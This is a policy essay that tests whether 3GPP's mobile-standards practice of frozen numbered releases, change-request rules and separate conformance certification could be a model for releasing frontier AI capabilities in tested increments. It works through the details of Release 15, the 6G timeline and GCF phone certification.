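# 3GPP's numbered releases as a model for the staged release of AI capabilities

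## What 3GPP is and what it would mean to copy it for AI

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the technical specifications for the world's mobile networks. It began with 3G, went on to 4G and 5G, and is now working on 6G. It publishes its specifications in numbered sets called releases. Each release has an agreed list of features, which are new or substantially enhanced functions that the members have described in advance. After a date called the freeze, 3GPP adds no more functions to that release, and any later additions have to go into another one. 3GPP completed Release 19 in December 2025. Release 21, the first to contain 6G specifications proper, is due to reach its final freeze in March 2029 (Lipford, 2026, *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*).

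AI companies have no such shared timetable. Each releases new models when it judges them ready, often with abilities the previous model lacked. Could new AI capabilities reach the public more the way mobile features do, in increments that have to pass tests first?

### Why phones need a shared text, and who writes it

A phone has to work with base stations from several manufacturers, including some whose engineers have never seen that phone, so the phone and the base station must match in a very large number of details. Lipford, who follows 3GPP's meetings for the US agency responsible for the emergency services' broadband network, gives an example from the early 6G work, where delegates have settled on low-density parity-check codes for data and polar codes for control information. Both add redundancy to a signal so that the receiver can repair errors. If a phone used one where the base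 station was set up for the other, the base station could not decode the signal.

The numbered releases serve the same purpose. 3GPP's *Releases* describes them as a stable platform on which developers can build at a given point, while new functions go into later releases. 3GPP's rules for specifications require each release to be a stable and internally consistent set of functions, and forbid members from adding new functions to an old release. Two companies that build to Release 15 independently should end up with equipment that works together.

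3GPP's working procedures (3GPP, 2026) describe it as a collaborative activity between seven standards organisations: ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TTA in Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. These organisational partners set general policy, supply money and staff, and jointly own the specifications, and 3GPP itself is not a legal entity. A company must join one of the partners to take part. Market representation partners advise on what the market wants but have no authority to set standards. They include the operators' association GSMA and the Global Certification Forum, which certifies phones.

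3GPP's newsletter *Highlights Issue 11* (2025) counts 856 member companies and organisations, and 176 meetings in 2025 with 27,000 registered delegates. There are fewer separate companies than members, because a multinational can join through several partners at once. *Understanding the Difference Between Participants and Contributors in a Standard-Development Process* (Casaccia, Petrovčič and Vuong, 2024) found that the 848 memberships in September 2023 came to about 550 companies. It also found that six companies (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) had written 54 percent of the contributions since 2016, while more than 300 members had written none. All three authors work for Qualcomm, which benefits if a few firms are seen as doing the inventing. They also acknowledge that counting documents gives a corrected typo the same weight as months of radio simulations. But the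 gap is so wide that it still seems safe to say a handful of equipment and chip makers do most of the drafting.

Working groups draft the specifications and report to three technical specification groups, which cover the radio network, the core network and terminals, and services and overall architecture. These three groups meet every quarter. A new piece of work needs the support of at least four members, and after that the groups try to decide everything by consensus. 3GPP defines consensus as general agreement, with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and says it need not mean unanimity. So one company cannot block a specification just by continuing to object, but a substantial group of companies can.

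If consensus fails, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. With 200 votes cast, a proposal needs 142 in favour, so 59 against are enough to block it. One corporate group can cast at most sixteen votes through its memberships, and at most eight through any one partner. These rules push competitors towards text that nearly all of them can accept.

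3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards* says that the specifications have "no legal standing" in themselves. They become official only when the partner organisations publish them as their own standards, which happens once a release is frozen. The partners promise their best efforts to publish promptly, and 3GPP urges them not to change the technical content. Even after publication, a standard is normally voluntary. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that, in general, market forces drive companies to adopt standards more than state mandates do. Phone makers have a strong market incentive to follow the specifications, because a phone that departs too far from them won't connect.

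### What a frontier AI model is

A frontier AI model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build them. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a file of code, into an output.

The weights start out random. In the first and longest part of training, software feeds the model passages of text and has it predict each next word or word fragment. The software then measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and by rewarding successful attempts at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

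For a mobile feature, 3GPP delegates write down what the phone and the network shall do, and engineers then build equipment that does it. No one specifies an AI model's abilities in that way. The developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the tasks to reward, then trains the model and tests it to find out what it can do. Developers can still aim for a particular ability. A company that wants a model that programs better trains it on more programming, and this usually works. But the training also changes the model in other ways, some of which the company did not particularly want.

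That is why people in the field speak of capabilities rather than features. A capability is something a model can do when someone competent prompts it well, gives it suitable tools or trains it further, whether or not the developer intended it. Finding flaws in software is one capability, whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. A capability evaluation is a test that estimates what a model can do. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm from a capability the model already has, so a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and protecting the weights from theft.

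Training a model, using it inside the company and offering it to the public are separate stages. The developer can test intermediate copies during training. Once training ends, the company's staff may use the model for weeks or months to write code or run research before any outsider sees it. The developer may then sell public access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on its own machines, which lets it change or withdraw the service later. It may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot recall them afterwards.

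*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that serious risks may emerge during a frontier model's development as well as its deployment. For instance, thieves might copy the weights while the model is still secret. A gate is a decision point that a model may not pass until it has met a stated condition. Its position matters, because a gate before the public launch does not restrict use inside the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes "release gate regulation", in which companies would share the results of their safety tests, independent bodies would take over some of the testing in time, and regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be released. If a model failed, regulators could send it back for more tests, safeguards or training. The proposal also allows for tests during training, which could reveal problems earlier.

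The word "release" is confusing here because it has two meanings. A 3GPP release is a set of documents, which manufacturers turn into products on their own schedules. When a company releases an AI model, it gives people a working system that same day.

### The proposal as an argument

Nobody appears to have proposed in print that AI developers should copy 3GPP's numbered releases, though several people have come close. Mueller and Yoo argue that private, voluntary standards are the best available way to govern AI, and they list mobile wireless networks among the technologies that standards have governed well. They call this approach "second-best" and say it should be compared with real governments rather than ideal ones. They concede that such standards are non-binding and that industry may capture the process. Their argument is for standards in general, and mobile networks are one of their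 examples.

Etienne Chaponniere, Qualcomm's vice president of technical standards, contrasted telecoms standards with AI standards at a panel in India in February 2026 (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, 2026). He said a telecoms company cannot ship a product that does not comply, because the product has to interoperate. AI standards, he said, are more about safety and tend to come after the products.

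Others have looked to finance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standard for new frontier models and takes as his template FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms under a government regulator, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) reports. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also turns to financial regulation, for binding safety rules that the industry would write under government oversight. The financial precedent mostly concerns who makes the rules and who enforces them. 3GPP would add something else, a worked method for dividing a fast-moving technology into instalments with agreed contents and dates. That seems reason enough to test the idea, even without an advocate to answer. (3GPP does write specifications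 for AI inside mobile networks, but it leaves the models themselves unspecified, as *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (2026) notes, so this is a separate matter from the proposal.)

Set out as an argument, the proposal has five premises:

1. 3GPP lets new functions into use only in tested increments.
2. Developers can describe AI capabilities in advance, as 3GPP members describe features.
3. Tests can show that a model does what it should and lacks what it should not have.
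4. A developer can hold back a capability that fails and let the rest go out.
5. Someone can make developers wait.

If all five premises hold, new AI capabilities could be released in tested increments, with 3GPP as the working precedent. The sections below examine them in order.

If the claim about 3GPP is false, releasing AI capabilities in tested increments might still be a good idea, but its supporters could no longer cite 3GPP as a precedent and would have to argue for it from scratch. Whether the claim is true depends largely on what "tested" means and on what exactly enters use when 3GPP finishes a release.

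The claim about advance description matters because testing requires a description to test against. An engineer can check whether a phone does what Release 15 requires because Release 15 was written before the phone was built. For an AI model, someone would have to write the equivalent before training finished, or find a looser kind of description that serves the same purpose.

Premise 3 contains two claims. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, testers have to rule out that a better prompt, a better tool or further training would have brought the ability out. Neither result quite shows that the model is safe. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, warns policymakers that companies often test for dangerous capabilities they hope not to find, which is different from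 verifying that a model is safe or reliable.

3GPP members routinely move work to the next release if they have not finished it in time. When 3GPP dropped the label "Release 2000", for example, most of its contents became Release 4 and some waited for Release 5. The equivalent for AI would be to launch a model with its programming skill intact but its skill at breaking into computers either missing or inaccessible to users. Promising that a skill is missing is very different from promising that users can't access it, and the proposal might need only the second, weaker promise.

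Thomas describes how a company that spends more on safety launches later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would have paid for its next model. Phone makers also compete hard, but they all need the same networks, so each has its own reason to follow the shared specifications. An AI model can be useful and sell without being compatible with any rival's model. Anyone who wants to copy 3GPP for AI therefore has to say who would hold back releases and with what power.

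## How a 3GPP release is specified, frozen and corrected

Premise 1 is that 3GPP lets new functions into use only in tested increments. *Technical Specification Group working methods* (TR 21.900, 2020) sets out 3GPP's procedure for producing these increments, from who may propose a feature to how the secretariat names its files. 3GPP last updated the document in December 2025. Most of the changes since 2020 are small, and the passage most relevant to premise 1, on freeze dates and unfinished tests, has the same wording.

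### From a proposal to an approved text

Suppose some members want to let a phone that has lost coverage make an emergency call through a nearby phone. They would probably start with a study item, sometimes called stage 0. A working group studies whether the idea is feasible, and perhaps whether it makes commercial sense, and writes a technical report. If the result is positive, the members submit a work item description. This form defines the scope, gives a schedule and names a rapporteur, who manages the work. The working groups may not begin substantial work until one of the three technical specification groups has approved the form.

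3GPP wants a feature's description to answer "what do I get for my money?" It treats each feature as an optional extra that operators and manufacturers may build or leave out, depending on their view of the market. A function can therefore be part of a frozen release without ever reaching a phone.

Delegates then divide the feature into building blocks, each normally within one part of the system, such as the terminal. They divide each block into tasks small enough to schedule. The time estimates for the tasks add up to an estimate for the feature. 3GPP calculates a target freeze date for the release from the estimates for all its features.

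3GPP writes the specification in three stages, a method it took from the ITU. Stage 1 describes the service from the user's standpoint. For the emergency call, it might require the call to go through within a certain number of seconds and the owner of the other phone to be unable to listen in. Stage 2 sets out the architecture, meaning which parts of the network are involved and what information passes between them. The delegates would decide, for example, which part of the network authorises a phone to relay calls and how the emergency services learn the caller's location. Stage 3 defines the protocols, which specify the exact messages and what each side must do on receiving them. Test specifications often follow, and 3GPP informally calls them stage 4.

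Each specification has a three-part version number that shows how far it has progressed. The first draft is version 0.0.0. When the working group thinks the text is at least 60 percent stable, it presents the draft to the technical specification group as version 1.0.0, for information. At about 80 percent, it submits version 2.0.0 for approval. 3GPP concedes that these percentages are "obviously subjective". They are estimates of how much the text will still change, and the working group can make them without building anything.

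When the group approves a specification, the first part of its version number changes to the release number, so a new specification for Release 15 goes straight from 2.0.0 to 15.0.0. After that, the second number rises with each version that contains technical changes, and the third with each version that contains only editorial changes. Version 15.3.0 is therefore a Release 15 text whose technical content 3GPP has revised three times since approving it.

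### What may still change after a freeze

Once a specification is approved, every technical change to it needs a change request, which any individual may raise. The request's cover sheet gives the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. The technical specification group must accept or reject the request as a whole. Each request must also have a category, and 3GPP automatically rejects any that can't be classified. The category largely determines whether the change is still possible after the release is frozen.

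| Category | Purpose | After the freeze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Repeats in a later release a change made to an earlier one | Allowed if the original change is allowed |
| B | Adds or deletes a feature | Only to make the specifications agree with each other |
| C | Modifies how a feature works | Only to make the specifications agree with each other |
| D | Improves the wording, with no effect on products | Not allowed |
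| F | Corrects an error or ambiguity | Only if the correction is essential |

3GPP normally freezes a whole release at once, when it judges that all the new features are defined and the specifications contain everything needed to implement them. After the freeze, a category F correction counts as essential only if an error or significant ambiguity makes a frequently occurring case go wrong. Delegates call such corrections FASMO, for "Frequent And Serious MisOperation". Category F corrections may also fix text where an earlier change request was copied in incorrectly.

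Categories B and C can still be used for alignment. For example, if the stage 2 text for the emergency call said that the relaying phone reports its battery level, but the stage 3 text contained no message for doing so, 3GPP could still add the message. A meeting may also approve a new or modified function for a frozen specification if it agrees by consensus that an exceptional case justifies it.

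The stages freeze one after another, and delegates may still be writing stage 3 more than a year after stage 1 was frozen. 3GPP tells readers to expect "a considerable number of refinements and corrections" for at least two years after the final freeze date.

School of Specs' *What a Release is, and what freezing one costs*, part of an online course on 3GPP's procedures, points out that corrections can be made to earlier releases but new functions can't be added to them. If delegates working on Release 19 find a serious error in a function that dates from Release 17, they should correct it in Releases 17 and 18 as well, using what 3GPP calls mirror change requests. But if 3GPP added a new function to Release 17 now, equipment built to that release last year might not work with equipment built to it next year.

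When 3GPP no longer wants to maintain a specification, it can close it. The document remains available, but 3GPP accepts no more changes to it, even to correct errors. 3GPP can also withdraw a specification that is obsolete and would confuse engineers. It first has to remove all references to it from other specifications, and it posts a notice asking outsiders for comments. Withdrawal affects only the documents, so phones already built to a withdrawn specification keep working.

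### Freezing on time, with or without the tests

Under 3GPP's rules, delegates should keep to the freeze date as far as possible and move any planned features that are not ready to the next release. They may have to remove text already in the specifications to avoid leaving what 3GPP calls "unworking stubs". If a feature needs only a few more months, the working group can ask for an extension, generally of no more than two quarterly meetings. 3GPP may also delay the freeze if so many important features are late that the release would contain little new.

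The rule that a late feature waits while the finished ones go ahead is the part of the procedure that best fits the proposal for AI. It seems to work reasonably well, although 3GPP's description of its releases as "approximately annual" is out of date. The functional freezes from Release 15 to Release 19 were between fifteen months and two years apart. However, a feature misses the freeze because its text is unfinished, not because it has failed a test, and in most cases no test for it exists yet.

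In the same passage of the rules, 3GPP recognises that test specifications will normally be finished some time after the specifications they belong to, and adds that this "shall not impede the freezing of the Release". In practice the gap is large. Olivier Genoud manages test development at ETSI, the European partner. Genoud (2026), in *Testing the conformance of mobile devices implemented based on the 3GPP standards*, explains that RAN5, the working group for phone tests, opens a test work item only if the core work item is complete and industry is interested. In April 2026, four months after 3GPP completed Release 19, Genoud still listed writing its conformance tests among the tasks ahead.

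If a change to a core specification affects existing tests, 3GPP says members should approve the matching changes to the tests before it publishes the new core text. This rule keeps the two sets of documents consistent, but it does not require any product to pass the tests.

3GPP reviews a design seriously before freezing it. Delegates study proposals for months, often with simulations, and engineers from competing companies check each other's text for mistakes. In the early 6G work, according to Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard* (2026), members have agreed to keep proven 5G technology and to extend it only where someone can demonstrate measurable gains. The secretariat also checks for syntax errors in certain machine-readable files, which describe the interfaces inside the core network. But the review covers a document, and a phone that follows it may not exist yet.

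The words "into use" in premise 1 are also a problem, because 3GPP doesn't decide when anyone starts using a function. The introduction to TR 21.900 says that industry implements the specifications "almost in parallel with the writing of them". Under a procedure for "early implementation", manufacturers can build a new feature into equipment that otherwise follows an older release, guided by a 3GPP report. An operator can also wait years after the freeze before switching a feature on.

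So premise 1 is false if it is about 3GPP releases themselves. They are increments with agreed contents and fairly dependable dates, but 3GPP issues them untested and doesn't control when they enter use. A supporter of the proposal could fairly reply that nobody can test a phone before it exists, and that what matters is whether someone tests it before it goes on sale. But then the precedent is the bodies that certify phones, which work to their own schedules, rather than 3GPP's releases.

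### Release 15 and its three drops

The first 5G specifications strained these rules considerably. In March 2017 a coalition that included AT&T, NTT DOCOMO, SK Telecom, Vodafone, Ericsson and Qualcomm persuaded 3GPP to finish the non-standalone 5G part of Release 15 early. In non-standalone 5G, a phone stays connected to a 4G network and adds a 5G radio link, so an operator could offer it without building a new core network. The aim was to allow large-scale trials and deployments as early as 2019 (Qualcomm, 2017).

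Release 15 therefore came out in three instalments, known in the industry as drops. Balazs Bertenyi of Nokia, who chaired 3GPP's radio group, gives the actual or planned date for freezing each drop's message formats in *RAN adjusts schedule for 2nd wave of 5G specifications* (2018). The formats for the early drop, which contained non-standalone 5G, froze in March 2018. Those for the main drop followed in September 2018, with standalone 5G, which has its own core network and can work without 4G. The late drop contained further ways of combining 4G and 5G equipment for operators moving from one to the other, and Bertenyi expected its formats to freeze in June 2019.

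Release 15 came in three drops, which made it hard to say when it had frozen. According to Signals Research Group's *No surprises expected from this week’s 3GPP meeting*, 3GPP declared the release frozen in June 2018, when it completed the standalone version, but changes continued until September. 3GPP's own table of releases now lists the functional freeze as March 2019.

Manufacturers were meanwhile building equipment, and some corrections were incompatible with what they had built. One River's *5G Specs Get Last Minute Update*, a reposted trade article from late 2018, reported at least eight change requests that 3GPP had marked as not backwards compatible. Operators and their suppliers had to agree whether to build to the June version, the September version or a mixture. Mobile World Live reported that operators had already begun to install network equipment by then.

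The problem was partly expected. RCR Wireless reported that when 3GPP agreed to the early drop in 2017, both supporters and opponents of the faster schedule wanted to leave room for incompatible changes after March 2018. They knew that an early text would contain mistakes and that correcting some of them properly might require such changes.

#### Why a small change can drop a call

In November 2018 the chairs of the radio groups responded with 3GPP's *Interoperability and compatibility of 5G specifications*, which separates changes to message formats from changes to how a function behaves. 3GPP defines many of its message formats in a notation called ASN.1. Each definition lists a message's fields, their order, and the values each may take. To save capacity on the radio link, the phone and the base station send little more than the values, packed together without labels. The receiver can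 tell where one field ends and the next begins only because it has the same definition as the sender.

Inserting one bit into a message can make a phone using an older version of the specification misread everything after it. Suppose a message consists of a three-bit cell number, a two-bit power level and a four-bit timer, and a new version inserts a one-bit flag after the cell number. A base station using the new version sends cell 5, flag 1, power level 1 and timer 12 as 101, 1, 01 and 1100, or 1011011100 in full. A phone using the old version reads the first three bits correctly as cell 5. It then reads the next two bits, 10, as power level 2 and the following four, 1110, as timer 14, with one bit left over.

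The chairs explain that, in a real network, a phone without the change may fail to decode the entire message, and the connection will then probably fail, dropping the user's call. Even a correction to a function that no operator plans to switch on for years can cause dropped calls today, because its field is in a message that every phone has to read.

Delegates can often avoid an incompatible format change by using ASN.1's extension mechanism, which lets a newer sender add fields that an older receiver skips, but the result can be less tidy and less efficient than changing the format directly. The chairs reported that none of the change requests for the December 2018 version contained an incompatible format change to the protocol that sets up and controls a phone's radio connection.

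Corrections that don't change the format are harder to classify but usually less dangerous. A function may fail without the correction, and also fail if only the phone or only the network adopts it. An old phone and a new base station then can't use that function together, but they couldn't before the correction either, and everything else still works. So the chairs ask which function the change affects, what happens if only one side adopts it, and what happens if neither does, rather than labelling the correction compatible or incompatible. The chairs also wrote that 3GPP approves a change request only if every company accepts it, which is stricter than its formal rules on consensus and voting.

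#### The way out, and its cost

The industry settled on the September 2018 version of Release 15 as the basis for the first 5G networks, together with selected corrections approved that December. 3GPP issues new versions every quarter, and according to RCR Wireless, all vendors should build to the same one for perfect interoperability. A release number alone therefore doesn't guarantee compatibility, since in 2018 two companies could both truthfully claim to have built to Release 15 and still have had incompatible equipment.

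The damage seems to have been limited. AT&T and Samsung told Mobile World Live that software updates could resolve the problem, and commercial 5G services opened in 2019, as the coalition had wanted. But the corrections took up the time of people who were also supposed to be writing the late drop. One participant quoted by Mobile World Live said that change requests had grown from 1,500 per quarterly meeting to more than 3,500, and described a "massive work overload". In December 2018 3GPP postponed the late drop by three months. Bertenyi attributed the delay to the "extreme focus" on making the first specifications stable, and insisted that it would not affect the first deployments.

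A strict application of the rule about dates would have moved the unfinished parts of the late drop to Release 16. 3GPP instead kept them in Release 15 and postponed the date by three months, which is within the extension its procedure allows for a late feature. It then decided that in future releases it would finish the physical layer, which determines how radio signals carry bits, three months before the higher-layer protocols that configure it. To make room for this gap, it also postponed the completion of Release 16 by three months.

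Bertenyi says only that the gap is meant to improve "completion stability". It probably helps because many settings in the physical layer need a matching field in a higher-layer message. If both layers freeze on the same day, a late change to the physical layer leaves the people writing the messages no time to update them, and the resulting mistakes have to be corrected after the freeze. 3GPP still freezes the two layers separately, as its timeline chart for Releases 19 and 20 shows. According to Qualcomm, the physical layer of Release 21 is due to freeze in September 2028 and the protocols in December.

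### The 6G calendar and the return to a single drop

3GPP is now working on Release 20, which has two parts. Jain and Chen (2026) explain in *3GPP Release 20* that the 5G-Advanced part will produce specifications in the normal way, while the 6G part consists only of studies. Manufacturers will get technical reports from these studies, but the 6G specifications they can build from will come in Release 21, along with more 5G-Advanced work. The table's dates for Release 20 come from Jain and Chen, and those for Release 21 come from Genoud.

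| Milestone | Release 20 (5G-Advanced part) | Release 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 freeze | June 2025 | March 2027 |
| Stage 2, at least 80 percent complete | June 2026 | March 2028 |
| Stage 2 freeze | September 2026 | June 2028 |
| Stage 3 freeze | March 2027 | December 2028 |
| Freeze of message formats and interface files | June 2027 | March 2029 |

Releases 20 and 21 each take two years from the first freeze to the last, and they overlap. 3GPP plans to freeze stage 3 of Release 20 and stage 1 of Release 21 in March 2027, and to approve the package of work for Release 21 that same month. The radio and system groups agreed the Release 21 timeline in a joint session in June 2026. School of Specs' *What SA#112 decided* explains that they had to agree it together because a date set by the system group alone would be worthless if the radio group then chose another.

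Device makers will start design work before March 2029. Qualcomm expects the features to become steadily more definite during 2027 and 2028, and device requirements to be largely stable after the functional freezes in late 2028. Manufacturers can therefore do much of their design work while the specifications are still changing, as they did with 5G.

3GPP plans to deliver Release 21 as what it calls "a single, comprehensive release", with no early drop this time and one final freeze of all its message formats. According to a summary of Light Reading's *3GPP sets March 2029 for first 6G standards code freeze*, 3GPP is doing this to avoid the problems of earlier multi-phase development and to keep interdependent parts aligned. That fits what happened with Release 15, where engineers were correcting one drop while writing the next, and manufacturers were already building to the first.

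With a single drop, no group of operators can get its preferred part early, as the 2017 coalition did. That may be easier to accept now, because commercial 6G is not expected until around 2030. 3GPP also needs to submit a complete set of specifications to the ITU before 2030, for the process that officially recognises a new mobile generation. The plan could still come under pressure if members ask for many ways of moving from 5G to 6G, since Release 15's late drop consisted entirely of migration options. In June 2026, 3GPP had not settled the question.

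3GPP's increments have worked well for adding features to an existing mobile system. But when 3GPP tried to divide the foundations of a new generation into smaller pieces, it had enough trouble that it has decided not to do so again.

The Release 21 calendar has no dates for tests. 3GPP requires its groups to design 6G features to be testable, Genoud notes, and RAN5 plans to look for ways to improve its own process. But if RAN5 keeps waiting for each core work item to finish, it will write most of the first 6G phone tests after the specifications have frozen.

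## How phones are tested against the specifications, and by whom

3GPP freezes a release without waiting for its tests, but makers have their phones tested before selling them. Much of this is conformance testing, which Genoud describes as connecting a device to a test system and running strictly defined tests to make sure that one product correctly implements a standard. The test system is a network simulator, radio equipment and software that stand in for the base stations and the core network. Engineers connect it to the phone by cable or, for the highest 5G frequencies, by radio inside a test chamber.

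### From a "shall" to a finished test

Fifteen of 3GPP's sixteen working groups write core specifications. The other, RAN5, writes the tests for phones and other mobile devices. RAN4, which sets radio requirements, writes the tests for base stations itself. *Conformance testing, and why a separate group writes the exam*, a chapter of an unofficial online course, explains that the tests have their own documents because, if one document held both, every clarification of a test would also be a change to the requirement. A limit on a transmitter's power takes one sentence, but a test of that limit has to specify the signal, the measurement bandwidth, the tolerance, the temperature and what counts as a pass.

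RAN5 normally opens a test work item after the matching core work is finished, but it can start sooner. 3GPP created the main specification for 5G protocol tests, TS 38.523-1, in November 2017 (3GPP, *Specification #: 38.523-1*, 2017), four months before the first 5G message formats froze.

Delegates search the core specification for statements of what a phone "shall" or "should" do. They turn these into test purposes, each of which specifies the phone's state, an event, and what the phone must then do. They group related test purposes into a test case and write the steps in prose.

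Working out the steps is slow because the simulator can only exchange radio messages with the phone. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Sherlock on Specs*, give the example of a 4G rule that a phone must update its registered location when a certain timer runs out. The simulator cannot set that timer, so 3GPP's test restarts the phone and sets off a chain of events that eventually starts it. They estimate that at least 88 percent of the existing test procedures need indirect steps like these, either to cause the triggering event or to observe the result. They also report that 52 companies produced 815 procedures in 2021, and that 3GPP had still met only 37 percent of the goals it set for test development in 2020.

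For protocol tests, RAN5 hands the finished prose to Task Force 160, a team of 22 specialists in 2026, many of them on loan from member companies. They code the tests in TTCN-3, a programming language that ETSI designed for testing. It has built-in timers and pass or fail verdicts, and it can import 3GPP's message definitions, so nobody has to copy them by hand.

Before RAN5 accepts the code, someone has to run it on a simulator against a device intended for use on real networks. If they find a mistake in the code or the prose, they submit a change request with the log of a successful run. According to ETSI, RAN5 has checked all its 5G protocol tests against different types of commercially available device. So RAN5 can't finish a test until somebody has built a device that contains the function. If 3GPP waited for finished tests before freezing a release, manufacturers would have to build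 products from a specification that was still changing.

In 2026 Task Force 160 maintained about 7,000 coded test cases for 3G, 4G and 5G, all of which test protocols, meaning messages and procedures. That figure excludes the radio tests that RAN5 also writes, which measure how well a phone transmits and receives.

### A paging test, step by step

When nobody is using a phone, it drops its radio connection to save power. It still listens for paging messages, in which the network lists the temporary identities of phones it is trying to reach, for example because of an incoming call. 3GPP's *8.1.1 RRC connection management procedures* sets out a test of how a 5G phone handles these messages. It quotes the core requirement that an idle phone must compare each identity in the message with its own and, if one matches, pass it to the software layer above.

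This happens inside the phone, where the simulator can't detect it, so RAN5 based the test on whether the phone sends a connection request shortly afterwards.

| State of the phone | Identities in the paging message | The phone passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | Three, all wrong | It sends no connection request within ten seconds |
| Idle | Two wrong and its own | It sends a connection request |
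| Inactive | Three, all wrong | It sends no request to resume within ten seconds |
| Inactive | Two wrong and its own | It sends a request to resume |

In the inactive state, the phone and the network suspend the connection but keep its settings so the phone can resume it quickly. The simulator runs the last two steps only if the phone's maker has declared support for this state on a standard form, the implementation conformance statement. 3GPP's *4 Overview* explains that testers use this form to decide which optional functions the phone has and which tests therefore apply. A companion table, 3GPP's *4.1 Protocol conformance test cases applicability*, links each test to a release and to a condition such as "UEs supporting 5G Core" (UE, for user equipment, is 3GPP's term for a phone or other device).

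The form makes optional features manageable, because a phone doesn't fail for lacking a function its maker never claimed. If a phone fails the test of an optional function, its maker could presumably disable the function, drop the claim and still get the rest of the phone through. This is about as close as the mobile industry comes to premise 4. But the maker can fill in the form only because its engineers, or its chip supplier's, put each function there on purpose.

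3GPP considers most of its protocol tests reproducible enough to run once. Some behaviour, such as moving from one cell to another, only has to be right in a certain proportion of attempts, for instance at least 90 percent, so those tests may need repeating. Some features have no test of their own because 3GPP judges that other tests cover them sufficiently.

### Regulators, industry bodies and operators

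A conformance test produces a result, and somebody then has to decide whether the results are good enough. Genoud distinguishes three kinds of certification.

Regulatory certification, or type approval, is the only kind of certification legally required to sell a device in a country or region. It usually covers health, electrical safety, interference with other equipment and the use of radio frequencies, so it is the kind least concerned with whether new 3GPP functions work. A phone could meet all these requirements and still fail to respond to any paging message.

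Industry certification covers functions and interoperability. It is usually voluntary and serves as a mark of quality. Two schemes certify devices built to 3GPP's specifications. The Global Certification Forum (GCF) has certified phones since 1999 and has members in every region. PTCRB began as a scheme for North American operators, and CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, administers it. Most of PTCRB's operators also belong to GCF, as Hill reported in *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem*.

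In private certification, an individual operator may run its own acceptance tests, tuned to its network's settings, and a maker may have to pass them before the operator will sell the phone through its shops. The operator's control over what it sells also makes the industry schemes less voluntary than they sound, since an operator that relies on GCF's results can refuse to sell a phone that has none.

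GCF certified 674 devices from 106 manufacturers in 2025. They included smartphones, cars, wearables and the wireless modules that go inside other products.

### How GCF chooses its tests

GCF says that no single operator could test every combination of hardware and software on its network. Its members share the work by agreeing on one set of tests, and they leave out whatever only one operator needs. According to a GCF white paper (2018), a proposal to certify a new technology needs broad support at a quarterly meeting of the steering group. If the members can't agree, they vote, and the proposal needs more than half of the manufacturers' votes and more than half of the operators'.

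An agreement group then picks some of the tests that 3GPP has written. For a large new technology, the members rank the tests by urgency and start with those they consider critical for early devices. The white paper says manufacturers and operators decide this jointly, whereas Hill reports that the operators decide, based on the features their networks have or will soon have. Probably both have a say, and the choice depends mostly on the operators' plans.

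Tests on GCF's list run on network simulators, which several companies make. A faulty simulator could pass a bad phone or fail a good one, so for each new test an independent laboratory has to confirm that a given simulator carries it out as the test specification requires. GCF adds the test to its certification criteria only after reviewing that evidence. A function can therefore be in a frozen release and have a finished 3GPP test, but still not count towards certification because no simulator has been validated for it.

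GCF's scheme relies on a supplier's declaration, in which the manufacturer states that its product meets the criteria. GCF doesn't test phones itself. The manufacturer works out which tests apply, and a laboratory accredited to the international standard for testing laboratories, which may be the manufacturer's own, runs the conformance tests. The phone also has to pass interoperability tests and field trials on several live networks that use equipment from different suppliers. The manufacturer then uploads detailed evidence and declares the phone certified.

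Makers vouch for their own phones, but they have to use validated simulators, GCF has a procedure for challenging a certification, and operators can look up which tests each phone underwent. Operators are also the makers' customers, and they suffer some of the harm if a phone malfunctions on their networks. Chip and phone makers run the same tests during development, so a phone that reaches formal certification has probably been through most of them already.

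#### The first 5G phones

GCF began work on 5G certification in January 2018, according to 3GPP's *5G device certification* (2018). In 2019, as the first 5G phones arrived, GCF's general manager, Lars Nielsen, told Hill that there were about 6,000 possible 5G test cases. That count allowed for the many frequency bands and configurations, so it isn't comparable with Task Force 160's 7,000. GCF had validated some of the 6,000, but Nielsen called these "a drop in the ocean".

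Nielsen expected GCF to certify its first 5G phones in the second half of 2019. He also thought that makers and operators could skip formal certification for simple devices, such as a stationary 5G router, and recalled that many early data-only 4G devices had gone uncertified. Voluntary certification seems to be weakest when a technology is new, because the tests aren't ready and both makers and operators want to start selling.

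GCF's certification did become stricter, and by January 2024 it covered twenty 5G bands and more than 250 combinations of 4G and 5G bands. A manufacturer generally has to meet the criteria in force at the time of testing, so a certificate from 2019 is evidence of much less than one from 2024. The tests also keep changing. *Conformance testing, and why a separate group writes the exam* counts 8,655 meeting documents about changing TS 38.523-1, compared with 11,787 for the core specification it is based on.

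### What a pass does not mean

The paging test uses only messages that a properly working network might send. Even the wrong identities would belong to other people's phones. A negative test instead sends the phone something the specification forbids, such as a command without the required proof that it comes from the real network, and checks that the phone rejects it.

3GPP has written few tests that cover forbidden content or missing protection. Park, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *DoLTEst*, found 14 among 993 test scenarios for 4G phones. Chen and colleagues counted 9 security tests among 665 for one of the two protocols involved. Both shares are about 1.4 percent, though the counts overlap and so are not independent.

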